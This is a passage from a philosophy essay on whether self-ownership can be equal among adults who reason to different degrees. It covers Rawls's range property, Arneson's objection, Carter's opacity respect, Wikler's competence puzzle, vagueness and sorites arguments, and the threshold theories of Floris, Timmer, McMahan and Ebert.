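Philosophers call this the variations objection. It differs from the arbitrariness objection, which concerns why the line falls at one degree and not just below, because it would arise even if nobody disputed the line's position. Kagan accepts that rights may differ between adults but thinks the differences are too small to matter. Threshold theorists have to reject (4), and since they accept (1) and nobody denies (2), they must show that (3) is false. This is awkward because they also think that a difference in reason explains why Clara owns herself and Anna does not.

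### Rawls's answer and the problem of luck

Rawls discussed this difficulty in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he based equality on the range property of being a moral person. "All we have to do is to select a range property," he wrote, and then give equal justice to everyone who has it. *Misadventures of Sentience* (Zuolo 2019), a paper on equality in animal ethics, defends this as an ordinary way of reasoning. Someone who lives just inside a country's border is as much a resident as someone who lives in the middle, and citizens have equal votes although some would use them better than others.

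These examples show that equality is compatible with variation, but not that equality is right in a given case. Everyone who scores above 0.9 for autonomy also shares a range property, so someone who wanted to give David more rights than Clara could use two ranges instead of one. Countries have a reason to treat all their residents alike, since people near the border obey the same laws and pay the same taxes as everyone else. Rawls needs a similar reason for treating all moral persons alike.

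Rawls suggested that a greater capacity for justice is "a natural asset like any other". People do not deserve the abilities they were born with, so if their claims varied with those abilities, the claims would depend on luck. But Floris (2023) objects in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality* that people also need luck to reach the threshold. If luck cannot justify giving more to the more capable of two people above the threshold, it is unclear how it can justify giving either of them more than someone below it.

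Someone might reply that reaching the threshold depends less on luck than reaching an exact score does, since Clara's life could have gone differently in many ways and still left her a moral person. Floris answers with two infants who both become moral persons, although one has a severe cognitive disability. That child came much closer to missing the threshold, so the two would not be equals if status depended on how little luck was involved. Thomas Christiano suggests that crossing the threshold changes what a being fundamentally is, while improving above it does not. Floris doubts that the contrast is so sharp, because it is far from clear that someone with barely enough reason to qualify could have been Sara, who has highly developed moral and intellectual powers.

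Andersson has a better version of Rawls's argument, on which luck should not affect people's claims unless there is a good explanation of why it should. Rawls has such an explanation for the threshold, because distributive justice is about sharing the products of cooperation, so only those who can keep to fair terms of cooperation have claims to a share. That explanation gives no reason to think that people who are better at cooperating have stronger claims. This is a good answer for distributive justice, but a defender of equal self-ownership needs a different explanation, because people do not own their bodies as a share of what society produces.

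### Arneson's reply

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, objects that Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences above the threshold. He has the same worry about the Kantian view that rational agency gives equal status to everyone who has it. He compares this view to a theory on which being tall is better than being short and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. That theory is consistent, but if height determines status because taller is better, it is hard to see why someone who is six foot six should not rank above someone who only just qualifies.

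Arneson extends the objection to the rights that libertarians defend. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attributed rights to beings with rationality, free will, moral agency and the ability to guide their lives by an overall conception of how to live. People have this last ability to different degrees, and Arneson so far sees no reason why the protection their rights give them should not vary with it.

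A defender of equality could look for an ability that does not come in degrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other beings in having desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. A smoker has such a desire if she wants her wish to quit to win out over her craving. A being either has some desires of this kind or has none. Arneson imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion against its ordinary desire to graze. That deer meets Frankfurt's condition, but nobody would think the revulsion gave it the rights of a person. Arneson also imagines wise aliens whose desires nearly always agree with their judgment, so they never need to reflect on them. They would fail Frankfurt's condition, although they seem to be persons.

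Followers of Kant sometimes point to the capacity to set ends, meaning to choose goals and act on them. Someone who sets modest goals exercises this capacity just as much as someone who sets grand ones. Arneson describes a creature that sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. It can set ends, yet this hardly makes it a person. The ability that matters seems to be choosing sensible goals at a reasonable pace after weighing complicated considerations, and some people do this much better than others. Claiming that everyone is equally able to try to do what is right does not solve the problem, because the ability to try probably varies too.

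Only abilities that vary from person to person therefore seem substantial enough to justify rights over oneself. Arneson believes that his right to live as he chooses counts for as much as anyone's, even though many people are more intelligent than he is. But he cannot say why it would be a mistake to give the most perceptive saints a higher status than the most unreflective villains.

His argument is strongest against the view that reason gives people rights because it is valuable, since more of a valuable thing is usually better. A defender of equality can answer by giving a reason to disregard David's advantage, or by showing that the advantage doesn't affect reason's role in giving people authority over their bodies.

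### Carter's opacity respect

Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, argues that others must disregard the advantage. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), he explains that this "opacity respect" means refusing to look inside other people to see how far above the minimum their abilities lie. He thinks there is something disrespectful about assessing the abilities that make someone a person. If nobody may act on the differences between Clara and David, everyone must treat them alike.

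Kagan's case for treating adults alike depends partly on how bad people are at judging one another's abilities. Arneson finds a similar defence of equality incomplete. Constitutional guarantees of equal protection cover people with severe dementia, though there is little doubt that their abilities are reduced. Carter's view does not depend on ignorance of people's abilities. It implies that a hospital that tested Clara to find out how firmly it had to respect her refusal would be disrespecting her even if the result was accurate.

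Carter can accept that some people reason better than others. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) holds that respect requires people not to act on assessments of each other's basic abilities above the minimum. This allows a surgeon to check whether a patient has reached the minimum, which somebody has to do, without wronging the patient. The surgeon can stop once he knows that the patient understands the decision, just as a barman can check that a customer is over eighteen without caring whether she is thirty or sixty.

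Self-ownership holds against everyone, so it matters who must show opacity respect. Carter has said that opacity respect may not suit every context, and his main example of one it does suit is the relation between the state and its citizens. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter 2019) distinguishes a version that binds only the state from a "twofold" version, in which individuals must also show opacity respect for each other's basic abilities, while the state must show it for certain other abilities as well. Equal self-ownership requires the twofold version, because people who do not act for the state, such as kidnappers and private surgeons, can also violate it. An orchestra could still choose the best violinist, since playing the violin is not one of the abilities that make someone a person.

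In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett applies the idea to a case very close to self-ownership, arguing that forcing offenders to undergo treatments that act on their brains violates the respect they are owed. A court that ordered such a treatment would be judging how well an offender's mind works and then altering it without his permission.

Critics have mostly attacked Carter over other matters. Gabriel Wollner objects that people often have to examine each other's natural abilities to help those born at a disadvantage. If opacity respect rules out compensating them, he thinks, that counts against opacity respect. This objection matters less for self-ownership, which concerns what others may do to a person's body, not what they must do to make up for bad luck. Floris objects that opacity respect does not suit children, who have a right to nurture and education that nobody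 can provide without looking closely at what a child can do. Threshold theorists can welcome this point because they already think that adults and children have different kinds of rights, and opacity respect would be owed only to adults.

A more serious question is why it would be disrespectful to look at how well someone reasons. Imagine that Clara's surgeon accepts her refusal but asks her to take an intelligence test so that he can record how binding it is. She would be insulted, but perhaps only because she believes that her score has nothing to do with her rights, which is what Carter is trying to establish. In a society where everyone took graded rights for granted, the test might cause no more offence than a tax form asking about income.

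Carter says that the reason for focusing on a range property must not itself rest on equality, or the argument would be circular. An appeal to privacy would avoid the circularity, but it would not cover people who give up their privacy. If David published his score and demanded stronger protection than Clara gets, Carter would want others to ignore the score. Using it would not intrude on David's privacy, so the objection would have to be that it is unfair to Clara. That unfairness is hard to explain without assuming that her rights are equal to his.

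Even if it is wrong to look into people's abilities, treating them equally might not reflect equal rights. Suppose a man leaves most of his money to the taller of his twin daughters, and some rule forbids the executor to measure them. The executor might reasonably divide the money equally, but the taller daughter would still be entitled to more. Carter can reply that people's status, unlike the legacy, doesn't exist before anyone inquires into it. He holds that status is a social construction, and that societies ought to base it on the range property rather than the underlying abilities. This reply suits a theory of citizenship better than it suits Vallentyne, who thinks that slaves fully owned themselves as a matter of moral fact, whatever their society had constructed.

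### Floris's conditions and the idea of deference

Floris thinks Carter's argument has the right structure, though opacity respect may not be the right attitude. On his view, differences above a threshold become irrelevant only if people owe everyone above it a moral attitude that gives them a reason to ignore those differences. The attitude must be *fitting*, as praise is for someone who has done something commendable. It must be *basic*, meaning important enough to support a commitment as serious as moral equality. And it must be *independent*, meaning that it does not presuppose that people are equals.

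Indifference would lead people to ignore each other's abilities, but it fails the test because nobody owes others indifference on account of their moral status. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall described a kind of respect that means recognising someone as a person, rather than admiring them, and argued that it cannot come in degrees. Floris replies that this is true only because persons are equals, so this kind of respect does not explain their equality. The attitude Carter proposes arguably fails for a similar reason.

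Floris describes what an answer to Arneson would look like but does not supply one, because he names no attitude that meets all three conditions. Vallentyne's theory suggests a candidate for self-ownership. He holds that autonomy calls for respect and not promotion. If so, respect in decisions about the body could mean deference, or letting a person's decision settle the matter. Deference is a fitting response to the capacity to decide, and a basic one for anybody who believes in self-ownership.

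It also seems independent, because the idea of letting someone's decision settle a matter involves no claim about equality. But if the deference is complete, equality follows. When no benefit to others can outweigh Clara's refusal to give marrow, David's refusal cannot be stronger than hers. So a threshold theorist who believes in full self-ownership does not need a separate reason to ignore David's advantage above the point at which deference becomes complete.

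A defender of the graded view will ask why Clara's self-ownership is complete. Perhaps only David reasons well enough for that, and extremely large benefits should override Clara's refusal. The candidate therefore narrows the variations objection to whether someone who reasons less well than others can still reason well enough for her decision to be final.

### Wikler's puzzle

The American philosopher Daniel Wikler considered a version of this question in a 1979 essay on paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities. Suppose Frank, an adult with a mild intellectual disability, scores 0.6 for reasoning ability, and Grace, who is gifted, scores 1. Frank wants to take out a loan on bad terms. Many people would think someone like Clara, who scores 0.8, may stop him for his own good, because she reasons better than he does and can see he will regret it. But Grace is as far above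 Clara as Clara is above Frank, and can see that many of Clara's decisions are foolish too. If a gap of 0.2 allows Clara to overrule Frank, it should allow Grace to overrule Clara.

Few average people would agree to this. Clara could object that Grace does not know what Clara values, but Clara may not know what Frank values either. She could say that people learn from their own mistakes, but so does Frank. She could point out that there are too few gifted people to supervise everyone else, but then only Grace's lack of time protects her. Clara needs a difference between her position and Frank's other than how each compares with someone cleverer.

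Wikler's solution is that competence means being able to handle the tasks of ordinary life. Height can work the same way. A person has to be tall enough to reach a light switch, but someone a foot taller does not turn on the light any better. If the task is to understand an ordinary loan and keep up the payments, Clara can do it. Grace could do it more easily, but this does not make her any more competent to borrow money. Frank cannot do it, so others may step in, but their greater ability gives them no authority over people who can manage the loan themselves.

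This answers Arneson's height analogy, which assumed that taller is better without limit. It also shows how (3) could be false, because when a capacity qualifies people to do something, having more of it than they need to qualify may not give them a greater right to do it.

But society sets the tasks a person must manage to count as competent. Frank might run his own life well on a small farm but struggle to in a city full of credit agreements and online accounts. If banks had to write contracts in plain language, he might become competent without any change in his abilities. If gifted people redesigned banking, housing and taxation to suit themselves, Clara might become incompetent without any change in hers. Her equality with Grace would then depend on who had designed the institutions they live under.

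Wikler later applied the puzzle to a future in which drugs or genetic changes have made most people far more intelligent. He argued that this majority would be justified in restricting the liberties of unenhanced people for their own good, just as the majority is now justified in restricting the liberties of people it considers incompetent. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version. Ordinary adults set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand, so beings much better at coordinating might think themselves entitled to arrangements that ordinary adults could not take part in.

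Frank can reasonably ask why the tasks should suit Clara and not him. The usual answer is that simpler institutions would deprive everybody else of something, such as a wider choice of loans. That may be true, but how to share such burdens fairly is a question the majority has an interest in deciding in its own favour. Clara can test her own view by imagining that Grace's friends are in charge. If she would expect them to explain things, offer help and avoid needless complication before making any decision for her, she owes the same to Frank. With that help, he may turn out to be competent.

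Grace might still be entitled to overrule Clara if the gap between them were large enough. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a paper that compares paternalism with political rule by the wise, offers the rough principle that taking charge of another person is plausibly justified when that person's competence is low enough and the one taking charge would do enough better. Knowing better is not sufficient. If both conditions have to hold independently, Grace has no authority over Clara, however clever she is, because Clara's competence is not low. But if the two conditions interact, so that a wider gap justifies taking charge of a more competent person, a being of vast intelligence could overrule anybody.

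### Enough reason to decide

Society has less influence over the ability people need to make decisions about their own bodies than over the ability they need to handle contracts or taxes. However a society arranges its institutions, a patient who refuses surgery has to understand roughly what the surgeon will do, what it may achieve and what will probably happen without it. Medicine keeps growing more complicated, but a doctor can usually explain such a choice in ordinary words. So Wikler's idea of adequacy gives more stable results for self-ownership than for contracts or taxes.

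Another reason equality may be easier to defend for self-ownership than for moral status in general is that self-ownership is mainly about who decides. Moral status includes how much someone's interests count, which could be a matter of degree. David will probably make better decisions than Clara, but she has as much right to decide about her marrow as he has to decide about his.

Andersson's defence of Rawls has the same structure. It rests on what a capacity enables people to take part in, not on how valuable the capacity is, so it avoids the inference that anyone who values reason must value greater powers of reason more highly. Andersson concedes that no comparable argument would be plausible for morality as a whole. The defence works because distributive justice is a limited subject, as is authority over one's own body.

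The argument requires a minimum higher than the bare ability to decide something. Otherwise Anna would qualify, and so would the creature that decides what to eat for lunch. But if the defender says that a self-owner must decide *well* enough, the quality of reasoning matters again, and it is unclear why it should stop mattering above the minimum.

A better answer is that the minimum is what a person needs to decide about the thing in question. Anna is refusing a needle and a strange room. She cannot refuse the operation in the sense that matters, because she does not know what it is or what will happen without it. Clara does know, and she refuses it. David may follow the survival statistics more closely, but he refuses nothing more than she does. Understanding still comes in degrees, but on this account it matters because it connects a person's will to a particular choice, and Clara understands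 enough for that.

This defence works best for refusals. A patient needs very little understanding to refuse to let a hospital use her body to help strangers, and any competent adult has that much. Consent requires more understanding. If a drug trial has complicated risks, David might understand what he is agreeing to while Clara does not. They would then have equal claims against being used but unequal powers to permit it, and full self-ownership requires both to be equal.

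A defender could reply that people can decide without mastering the details. Clara might say that she does not follow the statistics, but knows that the drug could kill her, trusts her doctor's advice and wants to take part. She understands the risk and has chosen whom to rely on, which most adults can do. Anna cannot, because she does not understand what she would be trusting someone else to decide. If such informed trust is enough for valid consent, the defence also covers the power to consent. But if valid consent requires a grasp of the probabilities, some competent adults do not fully own themselves.

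Andersson cautions that even if the reason for drawing a line does not support inequality above it, some other reason might, and this applies to self-ownership too. Perhaps being especially good at making decisions should count in its own right. A defender of equal self-ownership can ask for that other reason, and neither Arneson nor Kagan offers one specific to decisions about one's own body.

### A case that could decide between the views

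Comparing ordinary adults is unlikely to settle the matter, because the rival views have such similar implications for them. If reason qualifies people to decide for themselves, Clara and David have equal authority over their bodies. If authority grows with reason, they have nearly equal authority, and Kagan can explain why we should ignore the difference. The belief that their authority is exactly equal may also come from a general commitment to equality, in which case it cannot be evidence for a theory meant to justify that commitment.

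The two views would give different answers if the gap in reasoning were larger. Suppose a being who reasons as far above David as David reasons above Anna wants to operate on him for his own good. It has explained the operation in terms he can follow, and he has refused. If reason is a qualification, David's refusal settles the matter, and the being may only try to persuade him. If authority grows with reason, his refusal may have no more weight against the being's judgment than Anna's refusal has against David's judgment. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, holds that the possibility of enhancement worsens some conflicts among common beliefs about moral status but also offers new ways to understand why people are inviolable.

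If people who thought carefully about this case still judged that David's refusal should be final, that would be strong evidence against (3), provided they were not simply siding with the character most like themselves. They could check by putting themselves in the superior being's place. If David's refusal is final because he understands the operation, then Frank's refusal is also final whenever Frank understands the operation, even when David can see that Frank is making a mistake. Anyone who accepts this conclusion for David but not for Frank is relying on something other than understanding. Those who accept it for both have a principled reason for equal self-ownership, but they still need to find out how many adults understand the choices they face about their own bodies.

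## Whether every cutoff is arbitrary

Anyone who says that Clara understands enough to decide about her own body should be able to say how much understanding would be too little. John Locke, whose *Second Treatise* makes freedom depend on reason, met this difficulty in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (book IV, chapter iv), which he published at almost the same time. There he discusses people he called changelings. The word came from a folk belief that fairies stole human babies and left their own, and in Locke's day it also meant people with severe intellectual disabilities. Locke wrote that some of them had lived forty years without any appearance of reason, and he suggested that they were something between a man and a beast. When an imagined critic asks what they are, if they are neither, Locke answers that they are changelings, and that this is as good a word as the other two.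 He thought the suggestion shocked people only because they supposed that nature had fixed two kinds with nothing in between.

Locke's opponents were sure that a changeling had a rational soul because he had a human shape. Locke asked them to imagine that shape changing little by little. If the ears are slightly longer and the nose slightly flatter than usual, they start to hesitate. If the head becomes that of some other animal, they are certain that the creature is a monster without a rational soul. Locke asked them at which point in between the soul had gone.

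This was a good argument against judging souls by ears and noses, but reason can also diminish in small steps. Under the standard in the *Second Treatise* (section 60), people become free when they have "such a degree of reason" that others may suppose them capable of knowing the law and living within its rules. But people can know a law more or less well and keep it more or less reliably, so Locke's question about ears applies to his own standard. If there is no natural boundary between men and beasts, it is hard to see why there should be one between people who govern themselves and people whom others must govern.

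Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient version, taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. The version for self-ownership runs as follows, using the imaginary autonomy scores of 0.95 for David and 0.2 for Anna.

1. David owns himself.
2. If a person owns himself, so does anyone whose score is only 0.001 lower.
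3. So Anna owns herself.

If David owns himself, applying (2) 750 times implies that Anna does too, and another 200 applications extend self-ownership to a being that cannot reason at all. The argument also works in reverse. If Anna does not own herself, and 0.001 more autonomy is never enough to make someone an owner, then David does not own himself either. So anyone who accepts (2) has to say that either everybody on the scale is a self-owner or nobody is. A threshold theorist must reject (2) and hold that, somewhere between Anna and David, a difference of 0.001 determines whether someone is a self-owner.

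Some libertarians admit that they cannot say where to draw the line. In May 2025 a reader asked the economist David Henderson whether government should set any limits on self-ownership. Henderson answered on Econlib, an economics website, that it should not for adults of sound mind. He thought that someone with an IQ of 40 was not of sound mind, but he called this arbitrary and admitted that he had no good argument against a cutoff of 30 or 50. A man with an IQ of 45 would own his body if the cutoff were 30 but not if it were 50. One commenter asked what would follow if the big difference in decision-making lay at 125, since many courts make elementary mistakes about probability. Henderson would surely have had an argument against 125, as he would against 5, so he could defend a rough range for the line but no exact point within it.

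### Vague lines and arbitrary lines

Whether that is a serious problem depends on whether his line is only vague or also arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer, 2025) defines the two faults separately. A threshold is vague if some degrees clearly meet it and others clearly don't, but there is no fact of the matter about those in between. It is arbitrary if nobody has a sufficient reason for putting it at one degree rather than another. Parents who let their children play outside until it gets dark have set a vague line for a good reason. If they say 7.43 p.m. instead, the line is exact, but they could not explain why they didn't choose 7.42.

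Many philosophers think the threshold for moral status is vague, as nightfall is, and that this vagueness is harmless. Allen Buchanan, for instance, bases moral status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. He allows that this capacity has a fuzzy lower boundary but points out that many cases on either side are uncontroversial.

Floris and Timmer reject this reply, but they first make it as strong as they can. Further thought may shrink the doubtful region, just as almost everyone agrees that a voting age of three is too low and one of thirty too high, and can then narrow the range. The region's position on the scale would not be arbitrary, since there are reasons why it lies no higher and no lower. Only the treatment of the people inside it would be arbitrary, because someone has to decide their cases one way or the other. On this reading, that arbitrariness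 is no objection to Henderson, because he has located the doubtful region and no better answer exists.

### Three accounts of vagueness

How far the reply helps depends on what vagueness is. Philosophers have traced it to language, to knowledge and to the world itself.

If vagueness lies in language, a vague word is one whose exact meaning people have never settled. "Bald" could mean having fewer than 10,000 hairs or fewer than 11,000, and "self-owner" might have any meaning that puts the line between 0.65 and 0.75. Premise (2) is then false, because however people settle the word, some step of 0.001 will cross the line, although no particular step crosses it on every way of settling the word. This explains where the sorites goes wrong, but it does not help a surgeon whose patient scores 0.69, because what he may do to her cannot depend on how English speakers have used a word. Someone still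 has to say which of the possible meanings picks out the property that matters morally.

If vagueness is a kind of ignorance, there is an exact line, but people cannot find out where it is. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, grants that this may be true of personhood. Nobody can say how many hairs separate the bald from the rest, but there may still be such a number. This account suits Vallentyne, who thinks that people own themselves whatever anyone believes about it, and it makes Henderson's admission an admission of ignorance. But it also commits Vallentyne to an unknown degree of rational agency that decides whether someone owns themselves, without explaining what could make that degree special. The way millions of speakers use the word "bald" might fix a number of hairs in some way too complicated to trace, but the limits of a surgeon's authority over a patient should not be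 set by anything like that.

If vagueness is a feature of the world, a patient at 0.69 neither definitely owns herself nor definitely fails to. Floris and Timmer understand vagueness this way, and they note that a theorist could then recommend caution. This is good advice about moral status, which only adds protection, so giving a crab more consideration than it is owed does it no harm. It is unclear what caution would mean for self-ownership, which also removes the protection of having others decide in one's interest. If the patient refuses surgery, a surgeon who accepts her refusal may let her die of a choice she did not understand, while one who overrides it may be assaulting someone who had the right to refuse.

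The philosopher Jessica Flanigan has used these accounts of vagueness to defend self-ownership, focusing on the boundaries of the body, acceptable risk and permissible action. Risk shows why critics think such boundaries are a problem. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* recounts that Nozick asked how probable a harm must be to violate someone's rights. He considered a fixed limit on expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability), but saw that this would not suit a tradition in which stealing even a penny or a pin violates a right. Yet Sobel points out that if every such risk counted as a full violation, nobody would be allowed to throw a stick for a dog.

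Part of a defence against the objection from vagueness applies to the line around agency. If vagueness alone refuted a theory, hardly any moral theory would survive, because they all need notions like harm, risk and consent, which have no exact boundaries. Doubt about the middle of a scale is also no reason to doubt its ends, so Henderson's trouble with the man at 45 does not make it uncertain whether Clara owns herself.

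But vagueness matters less at the boundaries of the body, risk and permissibility. Little usually depends on whether a shed hair is still part of its owner or a puff of smoke counts as a trespass. People can also settle doubtful cases by agreement. A man who wants to light a bonfire can ask his neighbour whether she minds the smoke, and if she doesn't, the exact limit on acceptable smoke no longer matters. Nobody can settle a doubt about agency this way, because the doubt is about whose agreement counts. If Ben says he is old enough to refuse surgery, that does not show that his answer has authority.

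A threshold for permissibility has a further advantage over one for self-ownership. Suppose that a large enough benefit to others can justify infringing someone's rights. When the benefit is barely large enough, the reasons for and against are almost equal, so someone who gets the limit slightly wrong does only a slight wrong. The reasons do not balance at a threshold for self-ownership. A surgeon ought to save a patient's life over her protest if she is just below the threshold, but he would commit a grave assault by doing the same to a patient just above it.

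### The edges of a grey area

Floris and Timmer argue that a grey area does not get rid of sharp lines. Suppose the grey area runs from 0.65 to 0.75, and a panel of doctors hears the case of everyone inside it. The panel would hear a girl at 0.65 but not one at 0.649, though nobody can explain why doubt should begin exactly there. A grey area without limits would cover the whole scale, so the theorist now has two unexplained lines instead of one.

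A defender of vagueness can reply that the edges of the grey area are grey too, so there is no first degree at which doubt begins. The reply is coherent, but it gives the doctors no guidance, since they must either hear a girl's case or refuse to hear it. Vagueness at every level may satisfy someone who cares only about moral truth, but anyone who has to decide what to do with a particular child must draw a line somewhere.

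The point about stakes is harder to answer. Vagueness is acceptable in a rule that a child must come in at nightfall, because nothing terrible happens if the child is ten minutes late. But the difference between having full moral status and lacking it is enormous. If the reasons for drawing a line don't settle exactly where it falls, they can hardly justify treating two beings on either side of it so differently. Narrowing the grey area reduces the number of people affected, but not how much is at stake for each of them.

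Timmer, one of the two philosophers, had earlier been more hopeful about thresholds in economic justice. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (Timmer 2021) describes a vague threshold as two overlapping ranges, such as having too little and having enough. People can agree that certain incomes are clear cases of deprivation without agreeing on an exact poverty line. For incomes in the overlap they need an extra rule, such as counting everyone there as poor, putting the burden of proof on whoever denies that someone is poor, or leaving the decision to officials. He argued that theories of this kind can meet the arbitrariness objection. Such theories probably fare better because money comes in any amount. A government unsure whether a family is poor can give it half the usual help, but it is much less clear what it would mean to give someone half the authority to refuse an operation.

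### Why water has a freezing point

Another way to escape the objection is to find a property that a being either has or lacks. An aircraft can fly at many speeds, but at any moment it is either flying faster than sound or it is not. Rawls's range property has the same structure, since a being is either within the range or outside it, however much the underlying abilities vary.

Floris and Timmer point out that there is an explanation for why each of these physical changes happens where it does. The structure of water explains why it freezes at 0 °C under ordinary pressure. A student who scores 50 per cent passes and one who scores 49 fails because a school has made that rule. Neither kind of explanation is available for moral status. No law of nature ties rights to a degree of autonomy, and a convention cannot justify a threshold, because a society could just as easily adopt one that excluded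 disabled people. The range property therefore still leaves the question of where the range begins.

Wikler's light switch suggests a third kind of explanation, in which the task itself determines how much ability is enough. For a patient refusing a life-saving operation, the task is to understand that she will die without it. This justifies a line much better than an IQ of 40 does, because it identifies something that people below the line cannot do, but it does not make the line exact. A girl of nine may know that death is permanent and that sick people die without fully understanding that she could die within days. The task shows roughly where the line belongs, but nobody can justify choosing one degree of understanding over the next within that region.

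Some properties may not depend on degrees. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor gave moral status to everything alive, because living things preserve themselves and pursue their own good. Floris and Timmer object that such a property still consists of simpler ones, and that the choice of which to include is arbitrary. Taylor's list includes reproduction, for instance, and it is not obvious why a creature that did everything else on the list should lack moral status. This objection is less damaging than the one about degrees, because someone could give reasons for or against including reproduction, but nobody can give a reason to set the cutoff at 0.700 rather than 0.699. This makes little difference to self-ownership, though, since all four abilities that people call reason come in degrees.

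Kagan's view that any autonomy at all brings some rights seems to avoid the need to choose a degree of autonomy as the cutoff. Floris and Timmer reject this view, but first defend it carefully. The defence is that autonomy requires having preferences and choosing between them, which requires taking in and remembering information. Whether a creature does this well enough to make choices looks like a plain fact, like whether water has frozen. Respecting the "choices" of a creature that cannot quite choose would make no sense, however close it came.

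They answer that scientists know what freezing is, whereas nobody has an agreed account of the least that could count as a choice. Brain scans might show exactly how much memory a lizard has without settling whether its use of that memory counts as choosing. So there is still a question about where the line falls, which becomes a question about where autonomy begins. This seems right, but it is a much smaller problem than the one threshold theorists face, because if rights start at zero and grow with autonomy, a lizard wrongly placed just outside the line loses almost nothing.

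The theory has a more serious problem higher up the scale, where it has to say how rights change as autonomy increases. Rights might keep growing in proportion to autonomy, which makes adults unequal. They might grow ever more slowly toward a ceiling they never reach, which makes adults slightly less unequal. Or every being with any autonomy might have the same rights, which makes Arneson's creature that decides to have lunch once a decade Clara's equal. Floris and Timmer think this is why theorists keep going back to thresholds, whether or not the thresholds are arbitrary.

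They also mention in a note that gradually developing abilities might at some point "click" together into something new, as parts do when the last one completes a machine. A theory of this kind would need to explain why one combination clicks and another does not. They think such a theory may be plausible for something as basic as consciousness, but they know of none for autonomy or rational agency.

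### A smaller step

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds and that these thresholds are bound to be arbitrary. They argue that less should therefore depend on them. Under their "moderate discontinuity view", crossing a threshold should make only a moderate difference, and any larger difference should depend on distance from the threshold.

In one example, the threshold on a scale of abilities is 5, a dolphin has ability 4, and a three-year-old child has ability 6. On the strong view, which the example is meant to challenge, the dolphin's moral status is 4 and the child's is 10, so the child counts two and a half times as much although their abilities are close. This difference is hard to justify because nobody has a principled reason for putting the threshold at 5 instead of 4, which would include the dolphin. On the moderate view, the child may count for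 somewhat more, perhaps up to twice as much, but being above the threshold cannot give her interests overwhelming priority.

The view comes in several versions. Moral status might jump a little at the line and then keep rising, or jump and then stay level. It might also rise up to the line and then level off without a jump, like graded rights with a ceiling. In that version, the line determines only where equality starts.

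This weakens the sorites considerably, because the argument depends on treating ownership as something a person simply has or lacks. If status comes in degrees, the true premise is that a being with slightly lower abilities has almost as much of it. The 750 steps from David to Anna then add up to a large loss of status, even though each step removes little or none.

But many people believe both that all persons have equal status and that persons stand far above other animals, and Floris and Timmer accept that the view does not allow both. Take a mouse, a dolphin, a three-year-old and an adult, in order of ability. The child does not stand far above the dolphin, so if the child and the adult are equals, the adult does not either. If the adult does stand far above the dolphin, it must be because of the gap in ability between them, and then the adult also stands above the child. Floris and Timmer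 give up the belief that persons stand far above other animals, and conclude, for example, that people may not harm dolphins or apes for entertainment or modest medical gains.

Their argument about the size of the step is persuasive. If a line could be drawn equally well in two places, a theory should not treat someone very differently depending on which it uses. But they give no reason for having any step at all. The version without a step is the easiest to defend, and people seem to hold the others mainly because they feel that becoming a person ought to make some difference.

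### McMahan's intermediate status and Ebert's four children

McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), like Vallentyne's theory, sets a threshold of psychological capacity. Concern for a being's good governs the killing of those below it, and respect for their worth governs the killing of those above it, who are all equals. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), McMahan admits that this is hard to believe of a growing child. Children's minds mature gradually, so it is implausible that each of us became everyone else's moral equal at one particular moment. Tim Mulgan had criticized the book for combining a world of continuous differences with moral ideas that need sharp boundaries, which he called "an essentially unstable combination." McMahan replied that Mulgan was obviously right.

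The revised theory has two thresholds. Below the lower one, an individual may be sacrificed whenever this prevents a greater harm. Above the higher one, people have full protection and may be sacrificed only to prevent a vastly greater harm to others like them. Between the two, protection rises steadily with capacity. This middle range includes very young children, some people with severe cognitive disabilities and some of the higher animals. An individual just past the lower threshold may be sacrificed to prevent a harm only slightly greater than would have been enough below it, and one just short of the higher threshold has almost full protection. A child who crosses the higher threshold therefore gains only a little.

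McMahan gives the individuals between the two thresholds a status of their own, rather than treating them as persons in case they are. But he sees a difficulty at the higher threshold. If it matters at all, it should prevent others from sacrificing a person just above it for the sake of those below. Yet that person may barely differ from those just below, so it seems absurd that no number of them could outweigh him. The theory also cannot give him less protection for only just qualifying, since everyone above the threshold is supposed to be equal.

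Ebert presses this point with four children, A, B, C and D, each very slightly more mature than the one before. A and B are just below the higher threshold, and C and D are just above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing A is permissible only to prevent a harm of 980, killing B only to prevent a harm of 990, and killing C or D only to prevent a harm of 1,000. If the harm is 985, it is permissible to kill A but wrong to kill B, because A is a few weeks less mature. C is less mature than D by the same amount, but this makes no difference to how either may be treated. Ebert finds nothing in the children that explains why such a gap should decide who may be killed below the threshold but be irrelevant above it. Moving the threshold down slightly would make A and B equals, and nobody could object that it was now in the wrong place.

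He had also objected to McMahan's earlier, cruder version, which gave everyone in between the same status. That version replaced one large jump with two smaller ones, and Ebert thought there should be no jump at all. The revised version has none, but it still has the point at which differences stop counting. How much this matters is open to dispute. The numbers for A and B are so close that few real emergencies would fall between them, and in those few, the reasons for and against killing A would be nearly equal. Ebert is right that the threshold has no justification, but its exact position in the revised version rarely affects anyone, and Floris and Timmer would count that as success.

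### A property that works like a switch

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, draws the more radical conclusion that people who want to keep moral equality must base it on a binary property that is not a threshold on some scale. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning the capacity to have experiences of any kind.

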